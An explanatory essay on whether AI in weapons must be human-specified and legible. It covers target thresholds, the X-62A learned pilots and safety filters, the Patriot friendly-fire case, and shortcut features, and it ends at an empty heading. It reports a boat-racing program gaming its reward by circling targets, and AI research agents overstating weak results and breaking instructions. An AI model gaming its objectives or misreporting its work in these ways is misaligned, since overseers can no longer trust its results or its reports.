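# Human programming and legible reasoning as conditions for using AI in weapons

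## What it means for a weapon's AI to be programmed and understood

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in camera footage, steer drones and missiles, and, away from the battlefield, sort intelligence and draft plans. Most of the debate concerns two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. That approval can be a weak safeguard because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

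The US Department of Defense (in Directive 3000.09), the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share a definition of an autonomous weapon system that Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, so it is broader than it sounds. A purely mechanical device can meet it, and so can a system whose workings anyone can follow.

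One claim about all these systems is that today's AI is effective in a weapon only where people have knowingly specified what it is to do. The second part of the claim is that something important is lost once people can no longer understand the AI's reasoning, whether the AI helps to operate a weapon or to design one. "Reasoning" here can mean just the computation that leads from an input to an output. The claim is therefore compatible with Wood and Rebera's view, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), that machines execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, decide anything.

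Put together, the two parts make an argument:

1. People make a weapon's AI effective by specifying it, that is, by knowingly fixing its task, data, objective, limits, thresholds and tests.
2. Because they specified it, they can foresee what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong.
3. If they cannot follow its reasoning, they lose that ability.
4. Its use in weapons then becomes unsafe, or leaves nobody properly answerable for the results.

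The campaign group Article 36 makes a closely related argument. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users must understand a system to predict it, predict it to control it, and control it to be responsible for what it does. They want a ban on weapons that users cannot sufficiently understand.

The idea that people make the AI effective by specifying it is true in one sense but doubtful in another. Many current systems contain a learned model, a program whose decision rule no person wrote. Engineers choose the task, the data and the objective, and training on the data produces the rule. Wood and Rebera add that people may not know which elements of the program come from direct human input, which follow logically from that input, and which come from statistical patterns in the data. Saying that people "programmed" such a system therefore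 implies less human specification than saying they programmed a payroll system.

That in turn weakens the inference that people who specify a program can foresee what it will do. *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, a legal and ethical case for prohibition, argues that even the most advanced computer scientists cannot foresee what weapons with learning programs will do. Kroll, by contrast, argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Both positions seem overstated. People routinely forecast the output of a well-tested image recogniser, so long as conditions stay familiar. But they can know what a program was designed to do and what outputs it has produced without knowing the rule it will apply to the next image.

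The conclusion also combines two charges, that opacity makes a weapon unsafe and that it undermines accountability, and one can hold without the other. Whether an opaque system is unsafe depends partly on the people and equipment around it. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque recogniser that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and stands down, no harm follows. If the same recogniser is inside an autonomous weapon, perhaps out of radio range, there may be nobody to stop the attack, and users could not have set limits against an error they had no way of imagining. An organisation can always appoint someone to take the blame, but Moyes objects that a person who did not understand the system would then be accountable on paper without being morally responsible.

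The hardest dispute is over whether people can foresee what a system will do if they cannot follow its reasoning. The answer depends on the kind of AI and on the distinction between predicting a system and understanding it.

### Four kinds of AI in and around weapons

Some weapons follow written rules. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, describes how Israel's Iron Dome shoots down incoming rockets: radar detects an object, and the system checks features such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. An engineer can write out such a check line by line, which is why Wood and Rebera regard rule-based AI as generally transparent. But this transparency gives the operator little extra time, and a human is far less able than such a system to monitor and react.

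To build a learned image recogniser, engineers instead gather pictures with labels ("tank", "lorry"), and training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, drones of the kind now flying in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to judge whether something is a target. The Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone used there, can complete its attack unaided, including the final strike, once a human has selected the target.

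A control policy is a program that turns sensor readings into movements, and engineers can have it learn by trial and reward. For example, an interceptor drone could practise in a simulator, gaining points when it closes on its target and losing them when it crashes. People would write the simulator and the scoring rules, but the policy would learn the manoeuvres without anyone writing them.

Language models generate text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. A planning staff might use one to summarise reports and propose courses of action. Many of these models write a "chain of thought" before the answer, which reads like plain-language reasoning but may not match the underlying computation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decision-making, describes their behaviour as difficult to anticipate even when they function as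 designed, but adds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has raised a concern about reliability rather than legibility, saying that frontier AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Transformer, which reports the remark, notes that he also offered to help improve them.

What a weapon's operator specifies has changed over time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces this change from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate a release point, through laser-guided bombs, whose operators marked the target with a laser, to satellite-guided bombs that needed only coordinates. With the automatic target recognition now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area. Because this set is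 a description rather than a location, a learned model has to determine which objects on the ground fit it.

The discussion so far concerns AI used to operate a weapon, where its output becomes an action or a recommendation in a particular place, sometimes within seconds. When AI is used to design a weapon, its output is something engineers can test, such as a wing shape, a circuit or a piece of guidance code. They can load a strut until it breaks even if they don't know why the software proposed it. Testing gives less assurance when the thing designed is itself a learned model, because the model is still opaque when the weapon is used.

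### Predictability and legibility

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes predictability from what he terms understandability, or legibility, two qualities that people tend to conflate. An AI system should do what its users expect, and do so "for intelligible reasons". Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. Legibility is the degree to which a given person can follow why a system produced an output. Opacity is the lack of legibility, whatever its cause.

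Predictability is also different from reliability. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* that failure can be predictable. A vehicle-recognition system that misses every vehicle in snow is useless in those conditions, but a commander who knows this can avoid using it there.

A system can be both predictable and legible. A thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature drops below the set level, and anyone can see why. An interceptor that fires at objects above a certain speed on a certain heading is also predictable and legible.

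Understanding how a weapon works gives little ability to predict its effects when its surroundings are unknown. A landmine follows a simple rule, exploding under enough pressure, but the person who lays it cannot know whether a soldier or a child will step on it. For this reason, Minor and colleagues want limits on the time and space in which a weapon operates, as well as an understanding of its technology.

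The reverse combination, a system that is predictable but opaque, is the one that threatens the argument. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of dogs. Owners learn what their dogs will do without a theory of how dogs think, and armies have relied on animals for centuries. His military example is an opaque system that is tested under a great many conditions and works as intended every time. He sees no reason not to trust it, since people trust one another without being able to see into one another's minds.

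Lastly, a system may be neither programmed by humans nor understood by them. A familiar example is a chatbot that gives different advice when the user rewords the question. A language model that proposes courses of action to a headquarters can behave the same way, with more at stake.

Systems can move between these groups. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that predictability and understandability vary with the user's capacities and the environment. A tank recogniser that testers found dependable in summer may become erratic in a ruined city in winter. Such a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use is called distribution shift.

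Legibility can help people predict how a weapon's AI will behave in conditions that its test record doesn't cover. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) defines an intelligible system partly as one where users know which factors caused an action and can therefore predict how a different situation would have changed it. Someone who knows that the recogniser responds to a long barrel can guess how it will classify a lorry carrying drainpipes, even if no tester ever tried one, but someone with only a test score can't. The argument is therefore wrong that losing legibility removes all foresight. People can still predict what the system will do in conditions they have tested, but they lose the means of extending those predictions to untested conditions, which are common in war.

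Wood concedes that nobody can use an opaque system with complete confidence, and that a fundamentally unpredictable weapon would be impermissible. His answer is that users can become familiar with a system, as a handler does with a dog or a tank commander with a vehicle. This is reasonable for equipment that stays the same, but it looks weaker for software that developers retrain every few weeks. Wood and Rebera observe that at this pace, a new version can replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

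### Legible to whom

A black box may be opaque to some people or to everyone. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) distinguishes a proprietary system, which its makers may fully understand, from one too complex for any human to comprehend. Wood and Rebera similarly distinguish opacity in practice, where the user lacks the skill or time to understand the system, from opacity in principle, where no user or developer could understand it.

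Legible reasoning can also refer to two different things, and which one is useful depends on the reader's job. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings in terms people can understand. An explanation is an account of an output given to a user, and it may not match the real computation. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency in military AI, gives the example of a simple surrogate model that developers fit to the outputs of a complex one. The surrogate approximates the original and may miss much of what goes on inside it.

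Engineers need to trace a failure to its source in the training data, a sensor or the code. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that a lack of explainability hinders this diagnosis. In an earlier article, Wood argued that explainability is mainly useful to engineers, while soldiers gain more from being able to predict a system they work with closely.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that mechanical systems typically fail in repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context. Testers cannot try every context, so they need to know which features a recogniser relies on. They can then deliberately test cases where it is likely to fail.

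The operator needs to know much less about the machinery and more about what triggers it. Minor and colleagues expect users to have a working account of the external conditions that will lead the weapon to apply force, though not to be programmers. They think that some learned tank recognisers fail this test. A user who can say only that the weapon fires at things that resemble tanks in some unknown respect has stated the intent but explained very little. An operator of decision-support software also needs grounds for rejecting a recommendation.

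A commander has to judge whether a particular system will stay within the mission and the law in a given area for a given time. Marijan asks whether that requires knowing how each node of the system connects, and finds no agreed answer. It is hard to see how a commander would use that knowledge. Knowing the limits of the target profile, the set of conditions that count as a target, is more clearly useful because those limits bear directly on whether to send the weapon.

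Before a state uses a new weapon, its lawyers examine whether the weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this weapons review of the states bound by it. The lawyers need evidence that the weapon can distinguish lawful targets from civilians. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens by asking whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Someone who judges weapons by measured performance would say yes, if the results were good enough.

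Spazian and colleagues list what an investigation must establish after a death: why the system behaved as it did, why those effects followed, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated them and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. A failure rate from testing helps show what people could have anticipated, but not what caused a particular death. In Scientific American, an expert named Winfield likewise said of driverless cars that it is unacceptable to tell an investigator or a judge after a serious accident that nobody understands why the car did it. Investigation is even harder if the system could rewrite its own program during operation because, as Wood and Rebera point out, nobody can then say with certainty which code was running.

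## What people must specify before a weapon's AI works

Suppose an army wants a drone that watches a road and picks out the military vehicles in the traffic. Nobody can write a rule that turns several million pixel values into the label "military vehicle", so engineers train a model instead. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, note that learning from data made it possible to automate tasks that would have been extremely hard to program. They also expect armies to keep delegating limited functions to AI, and think it unlikely that AI will entirely replace human decision-making in the near future. People therefore have to decide where each function begins and ends.

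### From a list of targets to a trained model

The army starts with a list of target classes. It might want a single class, "military vehicle", or separate ones for tanks, troop carriers and missile launchers. It also has to decide how to classify awkward cases, such as a pickup with a mounted machine gun, which looks mostly civilian, or an army ambulance, which looks military but is protected by the law of war. The army must make these choices itself before training, because training cannot fix a bad list. For example, if the only classes are "military" and "civilian", the model will put the ambulance in one of them.

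People then gather and label example pictures, choosing the countries, seasons, heights and cameras they come from. Training finds visual features that separate the classes. Nobody picks those features, and some may come from the vehicles' surroundings, such as mud. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) mention ordinary distribution shift, such as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which engineers train a model on many landscapes but check it only on pictures from temperate Europe. As they tune it to do well there, it may get worse in other places that its training data covered. The pictures that engineers use for checking are therefore part of the specification too.

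The engineers also choose a training objective, a formula that scores the model's mistakes. For each vehicle, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimate of the probability that the vehicle is military. In a common objective, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the vehicle is military and the model's output is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the output is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training reduces the total penalty. People can make some mistakes count more, for example by multiplying the penalty by ten whenever the model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. But mistaking a school bus for a military vehicle is penalized the same as mistaking a delivery van for one, unless someone gives school buses extra weight.

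### Choosing the alarm threshold

The trained model produces scores, and someone has to choose the score at which the drone raises an alarm. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road and 50 of them are military. With a loose setting, the drone detects 90% of the military vehicles and raises false alarms on 2% of the civilian ones. That makes 45 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 70% of the alarms are correct. With a strict setting, it detects only 70% of the military vehicles but raises false alarms on 0.2% of the civilian ones. That makes 35 correct alarms and about two false ones, so about 95% are correct.

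On a quieter sector of the front, only five of the 1,000 vehicles might be military. The model and its error rates are the same, but now only about 18% of the vehicles it flags at the loose setting are military.

| Setting | Military vehicles among 1,000 | Correct alarms (average) | False alarms (average) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Strict | 50 | 35 | 1.9 | 95% |
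| Loose | 5 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| Strict | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 64% |

With 50 military vehicles on the road, moving from the loose setting to the strict one prevents about 17 false alarms but misses ten more military vehicles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm prompts an analyst to look at the video, 19 false alarms take a few minutes to check, but if it releases a munition, they are 19 attacks on civilian vehicles. The strict setting is better for anyone who thinks a false alarm is at least 0.6 times as bad as a missed military vehicle. With only five military vehicles, the strict setting misses just one more, so it is better for anyone who thinks a false alarm is more than about 0.06 times as bad as a miss.

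Data can supply every number in the table, and software can find the best threshold once someone has specified how bad one error is relative to the other. But the photographs don't show how many missed tanks are as bad as one destroyed civilian lorry. An army could train a second model to imitate its commanders' past choices, but the army would then have to choose which commanders to imitate.

### Connecting the model to a weapon

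People also set where and when the drone may operate. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires US systems to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A system that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. The boundary is an ordinary written rule that compares coordinates and involves no training. But it affects how well the learned part works, because the area determines the mix of traffic and therefore the share of alarms that are correct.

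People must also decide how to connect the model to the sensors and the weapon. The same recogniser can draw a box on an analyst's screen or arm a warhead. Engineers might require an alarm in three video frames in a row before anything happens. Three successive frames show almost the same picture of the same lorry, so a model that gets the first one wrong will probably get the others wrong as well. An engineer who assumed that errors in separate frames were independent would calculate that this rule cuts a false-alarm rate of 2% to 0.0008%, and the safeguard would be much weaker than intended.

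The army tests the drone before accepting it, and people choose the vehicles, the weather, the number of trials and the pass mark. A pass mark of "90% of alarms correct" means little unless they also state the mix of traffic, because the strict setting passes with 50 military vehicles on the road and fails with five. By then, people have specified nearly everything about the recogniser except how it tells one vehicle from another.

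### Rewards that miss their purpose

A recogniser learns from labels, whereas a control policy can learn from a reward. Rewards are easier to get wrong than labels, because a policy acts on its surroundings and can collect points in ways its designers never pictured. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program their team had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's own score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it, so the program could earn the reward they had specified without racing. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It scored about 20% more than human players on average but never finished the race.

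Designers of combat policies must also express a purpose in numbers. Greco (2026) gives a reward for a simulated aircraft that subtracts points for errors in altitude and heading, for departing from level flight, and for the distance still to cover. The aircraft gains 500 points for getting within 200 units of its goal and loses 500 if it leaves a set band of altitudes. Someone has to choose the weight of each term. If the penalty for departing from level flight is too heavy, the policy may learn to avoid the hard turns that a fight requires.

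What people let a policy observe also affects how long it takes to train. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation*, the documentation of a tool for training agents in simulations, describes an agent that learns to reach a waypoint across a grid with barriers. Training took one minute when the agent could observe the area around it and 30 minutes when it could observe only its own position. When the designers made the reward gentler, the 30 minutes fell to two.

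### The X-62A's learned pilots

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reports in *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that programs from four developers flew the aircraft in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations, as the programme's manager had expected.

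Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that its AI agents trained in millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of steadily stronger opponents, while fighter pilots and engineers shaped the training objectives. The company set pass marks for live flight, requiring the agent to win more than 90% of the fights it began from an attacking position and die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The test team would call off a fight if the aircraft dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

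Even so, in early flights the test pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively to take a gun shot. They recognized what was missing and suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved at once when engineers added it to the training. The agent had presumably learned to close fast because doing so won simulated fights. This looks like a milder version of the CoastRunners failure, though Shield AI attributes it to the gap between simulation and real flight, and both may have contributed.

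People made repairs of this kind throughout the programme. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* adds that engineers retrained the AI daily, updating the flight control laws overnight for the next morning's flight. Outsiders cannot easily tell how good the resulting AI was at dogfighting. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that officials would not say how often the AI beat the human-flown F-16, and that they described the purpose as showing they could test such agents safely. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely", but added that this was in the contest as the testers had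 structured it.

One of the programme's two ways of keeping a learned pilot within limits was to train and test the agent for compliance. According to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team did this for flight limits, collision avoidance, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear lines of fire. The update describes this work as "in advance of formal verification methods", so assurance rested on testing and safety pilots rather than proof.

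The other way was to put a separate, human-written mechanism between the pilot and the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built one for the X-62A. Engineers supply a mathematical model of the aircraft, a safety function h(x) that stays at or above zero while the aircraft in state x is within its limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. The software continually calculates whether the backup manoeuvre, begun now, would keep the aircraft within those limits. It then blends the two sets of commands:

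command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is well inside its limits, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the mechanism kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to break them.

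The pilot in those flights was human. The evidence for an AI pilot comes from a simulation study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a neural network flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft and a safety filter supplied the evasive commands. With this design, people can know that the aircraft will stay above a set altitude without understanding the network, provided that the engineers' model of the aircraft is accurate. But the design works only for limits that people can write as a formula, such as a minimum altitude. A rule like "do not fire at a civilian aircraft" is harder to write because the system must first recognise which aircraft are civilian.

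Newer tests have made the flying more realistic and the training faster, but people still choose the scenario and the limits. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still criticised the X-62A for lacking real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. In April 2026, AI agents using a live infrared sensor made 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). In a separate missile-evasion project, Lockheed Martin trained an agent in hours on billions of simulated missions and then flew it through more than a hundred live test points, as Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* reports. People defined the threat scenario, and a crew stood ready to intervene. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission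 Systems Upgrades* reports that in April the Air Force was also testing improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits that their users set.

### Patriot and the limits of written rules

Even a weapon that follows human-written rules instead of a learned model can be unsafe in the hands of a trained crew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence found that a symbol on the crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer and got no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence, in line with their rules of engagement.

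The software had applied its criteria correctly. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the features that the Patriot analysed. But the system's programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the British board of inquiry thought the criteria "very broad" and said that they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq. As with the loose setting in the road example, a broad definition was bound to produce a high share of false alarms, because few Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were flying and a great many allied aircraft were.

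The crew seem to have taken the symbol to mean more than it did. A Pentagon task force, quoted in MIT Technology Review, wrote that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". It added that this design suited heavy missile attacks, which the battery was not facing. The battery also had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal reports that the British findings named training as a key factor, alongside the criteria, the rules of engagement and the firing doctrine.

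According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed a failure in the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew. But transponders do fail, and the Patriot's rules needed to allow for that. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that the Patriot needed much more restrictive rules of engagement if it could not tell a missile from an aeroplane. The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot also shot down a US Navy jet during the war, killing its pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to his aircraft carrier.

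The Tornado's loss is evidence against the argument's second step, that people who specify a system can foresee what it will do. Engineers could have read every criterion in the Patriot's software, but the crew, who had to decide within minutes, relied on a symbol. A crew can use written rules to foresee what a system will do only if someone has taught them what the rules cover and where they are likely to go wrong.

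### How much of the specifying AI can do

In 2026, AI systems do much of the engineering that once seemed to require people. Anthropic said in its June post *When AI Builds Itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, a rating it made using its own models. OpenAI reported the same month that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These are the companies' own figures, and the share of code a model writes is weak evidence of who decided what the code was for.

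Independent evidence is more limited and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

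The agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors but misjudged what would count as an adequate answer. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Their own automated reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. They also broke explicit instructions about paper length and how long to spend exploring, so they did not reliably follow even a clear specification. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

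Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The models are also changing quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer ones. Still, the results contrast with those from tasks with a fixed score, such as improving the training of small language models, where agents have beaten human experts. An agent could plausibly improve the road recogniser in the same way once people had set the test. It is less clear that the agent would notice that the test contained no snow, or that the threshold suited a busier road. If agents acquire that kind of judgement, the case for human specification will need a different basis.

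### The Pentagon's rule on AI-written code

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War), took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires developers to treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. They must review and test it as rigorously as code that a person wrote, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. For each AI-enabled capability, officials must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

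The instruction exempts software that the department funds as research, technology development or prototypes, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A team could therefore let an AI write most of a prototype's guidance code without following these rules, and reviewers would get the finished code later. They might find it harder to question a working design than to help choose one.

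For now, AI-generated code seems to need substantial human review. Developers at a naval weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70% of it before it reaches production, according to an official cited in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* cites research that found more duplicated code and declining quality in organisations that adopted AI coding quickly without matching oversight.

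Review gets harder when AI also writes the tests. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) reports that AI tools can generate nearly complete applications and the tests for them. If one model writes both and misinterprets a requirement, the code and the test may share the mistake, and the reviewer will see a pass. The instruction makes AI-written tests subject to review too. But GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that the department is also trying out AI agents for parts of the approval that software needs before it can run. A person who approves a change without understanding it has not knowingly specified anything.

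### Which parts are still human

AI can already write code, label pictures, draft a reward and build test cases to a large extent, though with uneven quality, so these remain human tasks only where an organisation chooses to keep them so. The Pentagon's approval requirement is a policy that a later instruction could remove. Judging whether a test is adequate is still mostly left to people because current agents do it badly.

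People must specify the purposes of a weapon's AI, including what counts as a target and where and when the weapon may operate, and how many mistakes of each kind are tolerable. An army could ask a language model for a threshold and install whatever number it returned, and the weapon might then hit many military vehicles. But nobody could call it effective without first saying how many civilian vehicles it was acceptable to hit, and better engineering can't settle that. The need for people to specify nearly everything else about the AI is shrinking.

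## How a machine's reasoning becomes unreadable

Opacity in a weapon's AI has several causes, and what removes one may do nothing about the rest.

### Learned weights

The road recogniser receives a photograph as a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of red, green or blue at one point. A small colour picture, 224 pixels on each side, has 150,528 of them. The model multiplies small groups of these numbers by its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and adds up the results. If two brightness values are 0.9 and 0.2 and their weights are 1.5 and −2, the sum is 1.35 − 0.4 = 0.95. In a common design, the model replaces any negative sum with zero and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with different weights. After dozens of layers a single number z remains, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. If z is 2.2, the score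 is 0.9.

A model small enough for a drone's computer might have a few million weights and do 300 million multiplications per picture. Checking one multiplication a second, a person would need almost ten years to get through a single picture. They would then know that the model had calculated 0.9 correctly, but not which features of the vehicle produced that score. No single weight stands for "turret" or "red cross". If the model uses turrets at all, it probably represents them as a pattern across many intermediate numbers, each of which also contributes to other patterns. The model isn't completely unreadable, since the first layers often contain recognisable detectors of edges and colours.

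Engineers could remove this cause by returning to written rules or to a small model with a few human-chosen features. Kwik and Van Engers argue that military demand works against this. Armies want AI to move from fixed routines to classifying and prioritising targets, in places that sensors cover only partly and that change while the system is still computing. Simple models perform poorly in such conditions. Designers may also add randomness so that an enemy cannot learn the system's patterns, which makes its output harder for its own side to predict. An army that needs the performance will therefore probably keep the opaque model and rely on tools that look for human concepts in its weights.

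### Shortcut features

People can also be mistaken about what a learned rule is even when it is quite simple. Suppose engineers photograph 500 military vehicles, mostly at a muddy training area, and 500 civilian ones, mostly in town. As a result, 95% of the military vehicles are on mud and 95% of the civilian ones are on tarmac. Dust and distance make the vehicle's shape a weaker clue, correct in only 80% of the pictures.

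If the two clues go wrong independently, the model that minimises the −ln(p) penalty weights each clue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The background gets ln(95/5) = 2.94 and the shape ln(80/20) = 1.39. The model adds a clue's weight when the clue suggests a military vehicle and subtracts it when the clue suggests a civilian one.

| Picture | Sum (z) | Score for "military" |
|---|---|---|
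| Military shape on mud | 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33 | 0.99 |
| Military shape on tarmac | 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55 | 0.17 |
| Civilian shape on mud | −1.39 + 2.94 = 1.55 | 0.83 |
| Civilian shape on tarmac | −1.39 − 2.94 = −4.33 | 0.01 |

Whenever the clues disagree, the background determines the recogniser's output. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it is really detecting mud. It classifies 95% of new pictures from the same two places correctly, so it passes its test.

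The army then sends the recogniser to a region where armoured columns mostly keep to paved roads and farm traffic crosses the fields. Here only 10% of the military vehicles are on mud, but 60% of the civilian ones are. If 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the recogniser flags five of them and 570 civilian vehicles, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The remedy is to photograph both kinds of vehicle equally often on both surfaces. The background's odds become 50/50, its weight becomes ln(1) = 0, and the model has to use the shape. Its test score falls from 95% to 80%, but it now recognises vehicles better in any new place. An army that chose by test scores alone might well buy the model that detects mud instead. The remedy works only if somebody suspects the shortcut. In the Lieber Institute article, William Boothby, a retired air commodore who teaches law, warns that a system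 may reach right answers in tests for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous ones.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, tells a story of this kind in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA spent several days training a camera system to detect people, using Marines who walked around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to touch the system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system had apparently learned to recognise only walking people, because its training had shown it nothing else. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official. It is an anecdote rather than a published test, so it can't show how often such systems fail.

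An older and more famous story has much weaker evidence behind it. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs that its developers had held back from training, then failed when the Pentagon tried it. Someone noticed that the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty scenes on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, told the story in print in 1992. The independent writer Gwern Branwen later collected dozens of versions, which disagree about the decade, the country and what the network had really learned. Branwen found no report of the experiment behind any of them and concluded that the failure probably never happened. The story may have grown out of real research in the 1960s on recognising tanks in aerial photographs.

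This type of failure does happen. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays and showed that such a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so identifying the hospital was a useful shortcut for predicting it. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

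### Reasons given in words

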